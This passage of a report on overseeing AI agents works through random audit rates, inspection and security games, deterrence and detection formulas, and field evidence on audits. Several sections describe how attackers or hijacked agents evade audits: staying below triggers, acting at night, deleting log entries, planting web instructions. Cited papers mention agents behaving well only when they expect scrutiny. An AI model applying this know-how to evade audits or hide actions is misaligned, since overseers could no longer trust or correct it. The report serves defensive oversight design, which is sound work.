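Longer reviews may not help if the reviewer has nothing specific to do with the time. Becker and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried making people wait before answering and showing them half of the image at a time, but neither removed the rare-target effect. The example company should instead attach a specific check to each kind of request. For a payment, the reviewer could compare the bank account with the one on file. For a permission change, they could name the most damaging thing the change would let the agent do. Just asking reviewers to be thorough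 would probably produce more of the general checking that failed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Adding a second reviewer takes a lot of staff time, and experiments have produced mixed results on whether it reduces the rare-target effect. The extra time is easiest to spare for the 15 permission changes a week.

### Rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks. In Parasuraman's experiment, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for either common or rare targets, and concluded that mind wandering caused most of the misses of rare ones. A break or a change of task might restore attention, but neither study tested this.

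Rotation can also assign people to review work they don't understand. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern is unsurprising. The company should therefore rotate database reviews among people who know the database, rather than bring in staff from other departments to keep the programmers alert.

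Managers also affect how much reviewers care. Mitchell and colleagues advise against performance targets that reward volume, and against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when the task itself motivates them. False feedback also reduced the effect, but if a company lied to reviewers about their results, they would soon stop believing accurate feedback.

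### Practice without the agent

If skill helps people catch defects, reviewers need to keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the example company, each database reviewer could write a few changes by hand every month, and each payment reviewer could reconcile one supplier's account from the original invoices.

Regular practice for reviewers is the least tested of the remedies. *Looks Fine to Me* found differences in skill between people, which doesn't show that a few hours of practice a month would keep one person's catch rate from falling. If four reviewers each practiced for half a day a month, the company would lose two working days a month. It would also still have people who could do the work if it had to switch the agents off.

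## Setting the rate of random audits

Reviewers at the example company examine about 225 of the agents' 10,000 actions each week. Software limits what the other 9,775 can do, but nobody reviews them. The company can audit some of these by having someone examine them closely, usually after they have taken effect. The audit rate is the probability that a given action is audited.

### Why the selection has to be random

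Suppose the company audits every fiftieth action. An attacker who works out the pattern can avoid every audit by using the 49 actions in between. If software instead gives each action its own 2% chance of an audit, the company does the same amount of work on average, but any harmful action might be audited. Even an attacker who knows the rate can reduce the risk of being caught only by taking fewer harmful actions or making them harder to recognise.

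Attackers can avoid audits triggered by warning signs, such as an unusually large payment, as easily as audits on a fixed schedule, because they can stay below the trigger. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random sampling to these audits, since AI agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) point out in *Blindfold* that the selection must also stay hidden until the action is final, and auditing afterwards ensures this.

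### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they were working on how to verify arms control treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the work that followed, which extends to accounting, insurance and pollution. In an inspection game, an inspector who can't check everything faces an inspectee who might gain by breaking a rule.

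Ticket checks on public transport are a simple case, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through for Munich. Suppose that a ride costs €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and checking one passenger costs the operator €1.50. The payoffs are then:

| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator checks** | Operator +€1.50, passenger −€3 | Operator +€58.50, passenger −€60 |
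| **Operator doesn't check** | Operator +€3, passenger −€3 | Operator €0, passenger €0 |

If every passenger pays, the operator saves money by not checking. But when the operator stops checking, passengers save money by not paying. That makes checking worthwhile again, which in turn makes paying worthwhile. Neither side has a fixed choice that remains best once the other has responded to it.

The game reaches equilibrium only if both sides act at random. The operator checks 5% of passengers, which is the €3 fare divided by the €60 fine, so a dodger pays an average of €3 in fines and gains nothing. Passengers dodge 2.5% of the time, which is the €1.50 cost of a check divided by the fine, so the average check brings in exactly what it costs.

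In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus found that the city was checking at roughly the model's recommended rate, and suggested that the checks were not random enough. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could be checked.

A company auditing its agents collects no fines, but it faces the same cycle. While nobody attacks, audits cost money and find nothing, so managers want to cut them. Cutting them makes an attack more attractive. Harsher penalties don't solve this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an AI model that may misbehave and an auditor who bears the cost of checking. At equilibrium, the amount of misbehaviour depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, not on the penalty. If the penalty doubles, the auditor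 checks half as often and the amount of misbehaviour doesn't change.

The inspector can break the circle by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector who can make this commitment gets the inspectee to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. At the example company, leadership could write the audit rate into policy and pay for audits centrally, as it can for reviews.

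A fixed quota of audits is a weakness because a thief who sees the last one can act freely until the next period. Suppose an auditor makes exactly one check in a five-day week, the thief can see when it happens, and the thief would lose as much by being caught as they would gain from a successful theft. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor's best strategy is to pick each of the first four days with probability 1/6 and the last day with probability 1/3. The thief can still expect to gain two-thirds of the value of a successful theft. If the auditor instead checks each day with an independent probability of 1/5, the average is still one check a week, but the thief's expected gain falls to 60% of that value. The company should therefore let the number of audits vary from week to week.

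### How high a rate deters an attack

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime in general. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. What they stand to lose depends on the probability and severity of punishment.

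To apply this to audits, let g be what an attacker gains from an attack that nobody catches, and L what the attacker loses if the company catches it. L includes any job, contract or reputation that would go, and the attacker also has to give up g. Suppose for now that an audit always exposes a harmful action. At an audit rate of p, the attacker can expect to gain

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

An honest person gains nothing and loses nothing, so the attack stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero or below. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

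p ≥ g / (g + L).

If the attacker would gain $100,000 and stands to lose $900,000, the audit rate has to be at least 10%. If L is also $100,000, the rate has to be 50%, and as L approaches zero it approaches 100%. (In Becker's version the offender keeps the gain and pays a penalty, so the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. The two agree if the penalty equals g + L.)

Real auditors miss things, so the chance of detection is the audit rate multiplied by the catch rate. To reach the 10% threshold, the company needs to audit 12.5% of actions if the catch rate is 80%, or about 74% if it is 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers. If the catch rate is below 10%, even auditing every action would not be enough.

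False accusations weaken deterrence too. In Avenhaus's model of treaty verification, they make obeying the rules less attractive because an honest party may suffer anyway. A supplier that could lose its contract over an auditor's mistake has less to gain from staying honest.

The condition assumes that attackers care only about the average result, but Becker showed that their attitude to risk also matters. People who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty, while people who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of punishment. In the American crime data he cited, the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which suggests offenders who enjoy risk. If the same is true of people who attack companies, raising the audit rate will deter them more than threatening heavier penalties. But the data covered felonies such as burglary and robbery in the 1960s, so they are only a rough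 guide.

### Who has enough to lose

The threshold varies enormously between attackers. The amounts below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| Possible attacker | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with a valuable contract | $100,000 | $900,000 | 10% |
| Employee with a career to protect | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| Impostor who has spent two years building trust | $100,000 | $150,000 | 40% |
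| Outsider using a throwaway email account | $100,000 | $100 | 99.9% |

Audits can therefore deter employees and suppliers at a bearable cost. They can also deter a patient impostor, who would lose years of work if caught, but only from attacks that would gain little compared with the value of that work. If the impostor in the table could gain $1 million instead of $100,000, the chance of detection would have to be 87% to deter the attack. This fits Sobel's model of a patient enemy. Random audits may prevent small thefts or trial runs, but probably not the attack that the impostor behaved well to make possible.

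Anonymous outsiders are almost impossible to deter, because someone who plants an instruction on a web page loses very little if the company finds it and can plant another the next day. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a related situation in which a firm can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Unless the regulator invests enough to pass a threshold, more monitoring can add to its workload without reducing the total harm. Similarly, the example company gains little from catching a planted instruction unless it also closes the route by which the instruction arrived.

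It is harder to say how a penalty would work on an agent with bad aims of its own. In Agarwal's experiments, the "penalty" was a training signal that made a model less likely to repeat what the auditor had caught, and adjusting the signals over time reduced false answers on programming tasks by as much as 52%. A developer can use audits this way while training a model, but a company that only buys an agent usually can't. The experiments also dealt with wrong answers rather than a model hiding its intentions.

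Even people with a lot to lose will be deterred only if they know about the audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that a threshold like the one above applies when the auditor commits to a rate that others can observe. Otherwise people respond to the rate they think is in use, which in the paper's model may be lower than the real one. The company should therefore tell its staff and suppliers the audit rate but keep secret which actions it will audit.

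### The chance of catching an attack

Audits that don't deter an attacker can still limit the damage by exposing the attack before it is complete. The chance of catching it that early depends mainly on how many harmful actions it requires.

Let p be the audit rate, d the catch rate and k the number of harmful actions. The company catches any one of them with probability p × d, so the action escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the actions are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − pd)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

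1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ.

If 2% of actions are audited at random and audits catch 80% of the harmful actions they examine, the chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful actions is about 55%. If audits catch only 13.6%, the chance is about 13%.

| Harmful actions | 2% audited, 80% caught | 2% audited, 13.6% caught | 10% audited, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 10 | 15% | 3% | 57% |
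| 50 | 55% | 13% | 98% |
| 200 | 96% | 42% | Over 99.9% |

Random audits are thus a good way to discover a long campaign, such as an agent copying a few customer records every hour, but a very poor way to stop a single harmful action. An attacker who needs only one action to delete a database or empty an account has a 98.4% chance of escaping a 2% audit, and by the time an auditor looks, the damage is done. Every action that could cause a large and irreversible loss needs a check before it takes effect, which is why the company examines everything in its examined tier.

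Limits on single actions make audits more useful, because an attacker then needs many actions to do serious damage, and any of them might be audited. If agents can pay no more than $1,000 at a time without review, a thief needs at least 100 payments to take $100,000. If 2% of payments are audited and each audit has an 80% chance of catching a fraudulent payment, the audits have an 80% chance of exposing the theft before it is complete, even if nobody notices the unusual number of payments.

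The audit rate and the catch rate affect the result only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for audits of companies that hold personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book concludes that the detection rate matters more than how often the audits take place. Similarly, at the example company, raising auditors' catch rate from 13.6% to 80% would do as much as raising the audit rate almost sixfold, from 2% to nearly 12%.

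The formula overestimates the chance of catching a campaign when an auditor's mistakes are not independent. Fifty harmful actions in one campaign will probably look alike, and an auditor who doesn't recognise the first may not recognise the rest. Suppose that "80% caught" means that auditors always recognise 80% of the methods attackers use and never recognise the other 20%. At a 2% audit rate, the chance of catching a 50-action campaign then falls from 55% to 51%. For 200 actions it falls from 96% to 79%, and it cannot exceed 80% however long the campaign lasts.

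Adding a second auditor helps only if it recognises attack methods that the first one misses. The AI code reviewers in *CyberDual* (2026) caught 85% to 91% of planted attacks, but on one type of attack, two models from the same developer mostly missed the same attacks.

### What a run of clean audits proves

After some months, the company may have done 300 random audits without finding a bad action. By the rule of three, the 3/n rule from earlier sections, it can then be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all actions, including those it didn't audit, were bad. If a share r of all actions were bad, the chance that 300 random audits would miss all of them would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%.

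The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n over 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The 1% limit holds only if the auditors would have recognised every bad action. If they recognise a share d of bad actions, the limit after n clean audits is 3/(n × d). For 300 clean audits, that is 1.25% if they recognise 80% of bad actions, but 7.4% if they recognise 13.6%. The company therefore needs the results of seeded tests on its auditors before it can interpret their clean record.

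Even the 1% limit could still mean about 98 bad actions a week among the 9,775 that go unreviewed, far more than a serious attack would require. The company would need 30,000 clean audits to bring the limit down to one bad action in 10,000.

The rule also describes only the period the sample came from. Applying it to later periods assumes that the share of bad actions is a fixed property of the agents. More audits would not solve this, because a sample of today's actions cannot include an attack that starts tomorrow.

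It is also a mistake to treat the upper limit as a cautious estimate when deciding how much to spend. If each bad action cost $1,000, a rate of 1% would mean losing about $98,000 a week, and auditing nearly everything might seem worthwhile even though nobody has found a bad action. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits can backfire when used this way in later decisions. It recommends starting from an honest estimate based on everything already known, then accounting for its uncertainty. For the example company, that could mean starting from how often similar firms report attacks.

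### Choosing the rate by cost

Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the damage from crime plus the cost of reducing it. Catching nearly every offender would deter almost everyone, but the police and courts would cost too much. A company can set its audit rate in the same way. A higher rate takes more work from auditors but shortens the time before someone discovers an attack. In a model of inspections at nuclear and chemical plants, Avenhaus similarly assumes that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time before detection.

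Consider the company's 2,900 ordinary code edits a week. Suppose that:

- an audit costs $10, twice as much as a routine review, because it is more thorough;
- auditors catch 80% of the harmful edits they examine;
- an attacker gets control of a coding agent about once in a hundred weeks, makes five harmful edits a day and costs the company $5,000 a day until somebody notices.

At an audit rate of 2%, the company catches each harmful edit with probability 1.6%, so it takes an average of 62.5 harmful edits to catch one. At five harmful edits a day, the campaign lasts 12.5 days on average and costs the company $62,500. Spread over a hundred weeks, that loss averages $625 a week.

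| Audit rate | Weekly cost of audits | Average time to detection | Average loss per campaign | Average weekly loss | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $145 | 50 days | $250,000 | $2,500 | $2,645 |
| 1% | $290 | 25 days | $125,000 | $1,250 | $1,540 |
| 2% | $580 | 12.5 days | $62,500 | $625 | $1,205 |
| 5% | $1,450 | 5 days | $25,000 | $250 | $1,700 |
| 10% | $2,900 | 2.5 days | $12,500 | $125 | $3,025 |

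Of these rates, 2% is the cheapest. More generally, let N be the number of actions a week, c the cost of an audit, q the expected number of attacks a week, D the loss per day and h the number of harmful actions per day. The weekly total is

N × p × c + (q × D) / (h × p × d),

and it is lowest when

p = √[(q × D) / (h × d × N × c)].

With the figures above, the formula gives an audit rate of 2.1%. If the rate comes to 100% or more, the company should examine every action, preferably beforehand.

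The company can only guess at q, but a wrong guess matters less because the best audit rate grows with the square root of q. If attacks are four times as frequent as the company assumed, the best rate is only twice as high. A company that uses half or double the best rate pays 25% more than the minimum. A rough estimate of the frequency of attacks is therefore enough to choose a sensible audit rate, unless it is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

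The best audit rate also depends on the catch rate. If auditors caught only 13.6% of harmful edits, the best audit rate would be about 5% and the total weekly cost about $2,920, compared with about $1,200 if they caught 80%. The company would therefore save money by spending up to $1,700 a week on better tools and training for its auditors, if that raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 80%.

An attacker who knows the audit rate might slow down, making one harmful edit a day instead of five. The campaign would then last five times as long on average before somebody caught it, but the attacker would make the same number of edits. If each edit still did $1,000 of damage, the company would lose the same $62,500. The attacker could increase the loss by doing more damage with each edit, so the calculation applies only where other limits keep the damage from a single action small.

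#### Averages and worst cases

The audit rate with the lowest average cost may still allow a loss the company can't accept. At a 2% rate, the average campaign costs more than the $50,000 limit the company's leaders set for a single unexamined incident. Raising the rate to 2.5% would bring the average down to $50,000 and add only about $20 to the weekly total. But about one in twenty campaigns would still last three times as long as average and cost $150,000.

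To be 95% sure of catching a campaign before it costs $50,000, the company has to detect it within 50 harmful edits. This requires an audit rate of about 7.3%, or 211 edits a week, and raises the weekly total to about $2,280. Reducing the damage that one edit can do might be cheaper. If a tighter sandbox halved that damage, the company would have 100 harmful edits to catch the attacker, and an audit rate of about 3.7% would be enough.

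#### Delays and cheaper audits

The calculation so far is based on auditors examining an action on the day it happens. If they work a week behind, every campaign lasts seven days longer and costs another $35,000, or $350 a week on average. Completing the same audits within a day would save $300 a week. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% would save $375 a week but cost an extra $870. Companies with a backlog should therefore clear it before they increase the rate.

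Automation may reduce the cost of auditing each action. In two simulations, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used a filter to decide which records an AI auditor should examine in full. This cut the amount of text the auditor processed, which largely determines its cost, by 82% in one simulation and 86% in the other. The system still caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. But with only 20 attacks tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%, and an attacker who learns what the filter ignores can avoid the audit. Some audits should therefore bypass the filter and examine actions chosen at random from the full set.

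False alarms also add to the work of an audit. Jin and colleagues find that when people have little time to review what an AI system flags, the system's false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors. If an automated auditor wrongly flagged 3% of the 2,900 edits, people would have to investigate 87 false alarms a week, more than the 58 edits they would examine in a purely random 2% audit.

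#### Changing the rate later

A year of clean audits is a weak reason to lower the audit rate, partly because the rate affects what the company can learn. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model an organisation that uses past violations to decide when and how closely to monitor, while the underlying risk changes without its knowledge. It collects information only by monitoring, so its decisions today determine what it will know later. In the model, if the organisation considers only the immediate costs and benefits of each decision, its historical data are worthless.

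The example company could set a minimum rate, perhaps 1% for ordinary code edits, and keep to it however clean the agents' records are. Above that minimum, it should recalculate the rate when an input changes. For example, if the agents' weekly edits rise from 2,900 to 11,600 and nothing else changes, the best rate falls from 2.1% to about 1%, but the number of audits doubles from about 60 to about 120 a week.

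## Choosing what to audit and carrying it out

Suppose the example company can afford 100 audits a week across all its agents, at a cost of $1,000. If it spreads them in proportion to volume, every action, including a fraudulent payment, has a 1% chance of being audited. If the company instead uses 40 of the audits on the week's 100 payments and permission changes, the chance of auditing that fraudulent payment rises to 40%.

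Reviewers already see most of these actions beforehand, but in the seeded tests they missed some false invoices and most bad permission changes. An auditor who looks afterwards can also see what happened, not only what the agent proposed.

### What the other pathways lose

The extra 39 audits have to come from somewhere. One reasonable division is:

| Pathway | Actions a week | Audits in proportion to volume | Audits weighted by possible loss | Chance that a given action is picked |
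|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 6,000 | 60 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Code edits | 3,000 | 30 | 36 | 1.2% |
| Outgoing emails | 900 | 9 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Payments and permission changes | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40% |

Of the 36 audits of code edits, 29 go to ordinary edits, which keeps them at the 1% minimum, and the other seven go to the 100 edits that can touch the customer database.

The whole loss falls on lookups. Suppose an outsider uses an agent to copy customer records in 200 separate lookups, and auditors recognise 80% of the harmful lookups they examine. The chance of exposing the campaign falls from 80% to 27%, according to the detection formula. The company can partly reverse this drop by using most of its 12 lookup audits on customer records and few on public web pages.

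Auditing no lookups would free only 12 more audits a week, and an attacker who found out could then copy records indefinitely without risking an audit. The company would also stop learning about the pathway. If auditors check 12 lookups a week for a year, or 624 in total, and find no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of lookups were bad, again assuming that auditors recognise 80% of bad ones.

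### Dividing audits when the attacker is watching

Security games are mathematical models for dividing scarce guards or inspections among targets. The defender moves first by committing to a probability of inspecting each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which targets will actually be inspected, and then picks the target with the highest expected gain.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) applied this approach to organisations such as hospitals, whose staff may look at patients' records without a good reason. They assumed that the attacker learns the audit policy, either by watching or because the defender publishes it. They held that an audit system, like good encryption, should work even when its method is public. In their model, the defender also chooses how heavily to punish offenders, but punishment harms the defender too, because a fearful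 workplace is less productive.

The example company can use a simpler version. Suppose that one harmful action gains an attacker $50,000 if it is a payment or permission change, $30,000 if it is a code edit, and less than $29,000 if it is an email or lookup. Suppose also that an audit always exposes the action in time to undo the gain, and that the attacker has nothing else to lose. An action worth g, with audit probability p, then brings the attacker an average of

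(1 − p) × g.

When the company samples in proportion to volume, the attacker chooses a payment and expects $49,500. Each audit the company moves to payments and permission changes lowers this by $500, reaching $30,000 when they get 40 audits. Code edits are then almost as attractive, so the company has to divide any further audits between the two. The best division is about 41 audits for payments and permission changes and 59 for code edits, which leaves the attacker expecting about $29,400 from either.

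Emails and lookups get no audits in this solution. Blocki and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, under the best policy the attacker would either gain exactly as much from a target as from their favourite one, or the target has zero audit probability because the attacker wouldn't choose it even unwatched.

That conflicts with the advice to audit every pathway, but the model assumes that the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker, and the company is guessing. The division in the table raises the attacker's best expected gain by only about $600, to $30,000, and lets the company find out whether its guess was wrong, at least if the attack takes many actions.

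Even if the company spent all 100 audits on code edits, each edit would have only a 3.3% chance of being audited. To push the attacker's gain well below $30,000, the company would have to limit the damage that one edit can do.

Real audits are more complicated than these models. A payments specialist, for example, may be unable to judge database code. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) accounts for this by letting each auditor check only certain targets. Auditors also make mistakes, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists audits with noisy or partial results among its open problems.

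### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in August 2007. The airport had too few officers to watch every road and terminal at once. Police used a program called ARMOR to decide which inbound roads should have vehicle checkpoints and, from that November, which terminals should have dog patrols.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, explains that the program assumes attackers watch the police over time and then choose a road or decide not to attack. It also allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed group and an amateur, with an estimated probability for each. It then makes a weighted random choice. If the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C, it might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

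Before ARMOR, the police alternated their checkpoints, so one active today would be inactive tomorrow. Anyone who watched for a week could have predicted the schedule, though it may have felt varied to the officers.

In simulations, three dog units placed by ARMOR scored better than six placed at random, with every terminal equally likely. But the score used the same value estimates that ARMOR was designed to maximise, so the simulations couldn't test whether those estimates were right. At the airport, police arrested several people at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically for trying to bring in weapons by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, and the old schedule might have caught the same people.

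### Field evidence on audits

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. Villages normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

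Olken measured the effect independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. The missing money was the difference between the resulting cost estimate and the village's reported spending. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing share of reported spending by about eight percentage points.

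About 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural violations, such as badly kept ledgers, that could not prove theft. Audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6%.

Some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project in audited villages. Olken found some evidence that these jobs were a substitute for stealing, though officials might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. The risk of such shifts is another reason to keep at least a few audits on every pathway.

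Brazil's audits were closer to the random kind. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and checked how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. This 8% is relative to the existing level of corruption, so the effect is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points. The researchers did not design the lottery, but because it chose municipalities at random, the comparison is nearly as reliable as an experiment.

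In municipalities with local media to report the news, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the overall reduction to fear of legal consequences. They also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

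In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim report less encouraging results about the Brazilian audits' effect on civil servants. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The people who do the daily work may therefore respond less to audits than the politicians named in the report.

The most recent figures for companies come from ACFE's 2026 survey of fraud cases. Victim organisations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, and the fraud typically lasted eight months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. Only 44% of the victims carried out surprise audits.

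This comparison of cases probably exaggerates what the audits achieved. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, and a code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction, the same as surprise audits. A written code is unlikely to halve theft by itself. More likely, well-run organisations have codes, audits and many other safeguards, and lose less because of the combination.

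None of this evidence involved AI agents. The officials and employees stood to lose votes, jobs or their liberty, so the results are most relevant to a company's suppliers and to the staff who run its agents, not to anonymous attackers. The Brazilian evidence suggests that a company should tell all its suppliers when an audit of one of them has consequences. Beyond that, the methods of these audits are more likely to apply to AI agents than the size of their effects.

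### Making the draw

Software should decide at random whether to audit each action, after that action is final, on a system that neither the agents nor the people who run them can read or change. Auditors shouldn't choose the sample themselves because, as Pita and colleagues note, people are bad at being random and fall into patterns.

The Brazilian programme limited its auditors' discretion further. After the lottery chose a municipality, the central office issued a random selection of inspection orders, each naming a project to examine. Auditors who came across clear evidence of corruption elsewhere had to report it to the central office, which decided whether to issue another order. The example company could be less strict and let its auditors follow up anything suspicious, as long as these investigations come on top of the 100 random audits. Otherwise the investigations will gradually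 replace the random audits.

People will sometimes have good reasons to change the draw. ARMOR let police officers force or forbid a checkpoint, for example when they had specific intelligence, but warned them if the change strayed too far from the recommended probabilities. The company could let people postpone an audit but not cancel it, and record who asked for the delay.

### Records and real effects

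A random draw can only pick logged actions. If a hijacked agent can delete its own log entries, it can remove its worst actions before the draw, and the audit will miss them. The services that carry out the actions should therefore send their records to storage that the agents can't change. The company should also compare its totals each week with a source outside its own systems. If its log shows 80 payments and the bank statement shows 81, an auditor should examine the unlogged payment first.

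The auditor then needs evidence of what the action did. An agent's summary is the easiest thing to read, but an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. Better evidence exists for each pathway:

| Pathway | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| Payments | The bank's record of who received the money, the account details on file, and proof that the goods arrived |
| Permission changes | What the account can now reach, tested by using it |
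| Outgoing emails | The email service's delivery log, including hidden recipients |
| Code edits | The changed code, and what it does on a test machine |
| Lookups | The text that the agent received, and what it did next |

Olken's engineers did the same when they dug up the road instead of reading the receipts. Paperwork still has some value, since villages with better records tended to have less money missing, but it was rarely enough to tell whether anyone had stolen.

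The people under audit should not control the evidence either. In another part of Olken's experiment, villagers received anonymous comment forms about the road project. Missing spending fell by between five and nine percentage points, depending on the statistical method, when schools distributed the forms. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads linked to the village government distributed them, and the comments were more favourable. Olken suspects that the heads gave the forms to their supporters. At the example company, auditors should likewise collect records directly rather than ask the development team to send a selection.

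### Nights, holidays and long sessions

Agents can work at any hour, but auditors usually can't. In August 2021, US agencies warned that attackers were exploiting similar gaps. The advisory, FBI and CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), reported an increase in damaging ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, at times when offices are normally closed. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

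The advisory describes three attacks from that year. One, leading into the Mother's Day weekend, stopped an energy company's operations for a week. Another, over the Memorial Day weekend, halted meat production at plants in the United States and Australia. The third, over the Fourth of July weekend, spread through a remote-management tool to hundreds of organisations that used it or depended on a supplier that did. The agencies note that attackers get a head start when defenders are short-staffed.

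Three cases are too few to show how much more common such attacks are at weekends, and the advisory doesn't count them by day of the week. But an attacker who can choose the time has little reason to prefer normal working hours.

If each action has its own chance of an audit, actions taken at night and on weekends can be selected too, but damage can continue if nobody examines them until the office reopens. Suppose an attacker takes over a coding agent at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a three-day weekend and does $5,000 of damage a day. If auditors start work at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the company will already have lost about $18,000.

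The FBI and CISA recommend continuous monitoring over holidays and weekends, with security staff on call. The example company could have one person examine a few of the selected actions each day, starting with payments. It could also lower the agents' daily payment limit and wait until Tuesday to deploy finished code edits. CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays* (November 2021) adds that response plans should list whom to contact. The person on call needs authority to stop an agent without waiting for a manager.

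The August advisory suggests looking for logins at unusual times. This works less well for agents that run all night, because activity at 3 a.m. is normal for them. Comparing what an agent is doing with what it usually does at that hour is more useful.

Long sessions cause a different problem, because an audit is likely but may show only one harmless step in a harmful sequence. If an agent takes 400 actions and each has a 1% chance of being audited, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be. For some of the selected actions, the auditor should therefore go back to the user's original request, read what the agent had read before the action, and follow the session to its end. This matters most late in a session, when the software may have dropped an early instruction and the person supervising may have stopped reading the prompts.

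### How an audit programme becomes routine

An audit programme can still report 100 completed audits every week, meeting its quota, after it has stopped working. Auditors who have found nothing for months look for quicker ways to finish. They might read the agent's summary first and then only glance at the bank record, or put off difficult cases until someone cancels them.

Some of this is visible in records the company already has. Suppose 20% of agent actions happen outside office hours, but only eight of the last 100 completed audits involved such actions. A fair draw would produce eight or fewer about once in a thousand times, so somebody is probably skipping them. The company should make the same comparison for each pathway and each auditor. It should also watch for a falling median time per audit, more postponements and reports that repeat the same wording.

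The type of finding also matters. If auditors nearly always report missing forms or late entries and never determine whether the action was legitimate, they may be checking procedure because it is easier. The Indonesian auditors' findings looked much like this, even though money was missing.

Exceptions for senior staff can also weaken the programme. ACFE's investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of their cases. If a company exempts a senior manager's agents from the draw because their work is confidential, it creates a pathway that is never audited. It should instead send those audits to someone with the right clearance.

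Predictable timing may also make audits less effective over time. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds. They contrast this with Brazil's audit lottery, which politicians could not anticipate. The two places differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

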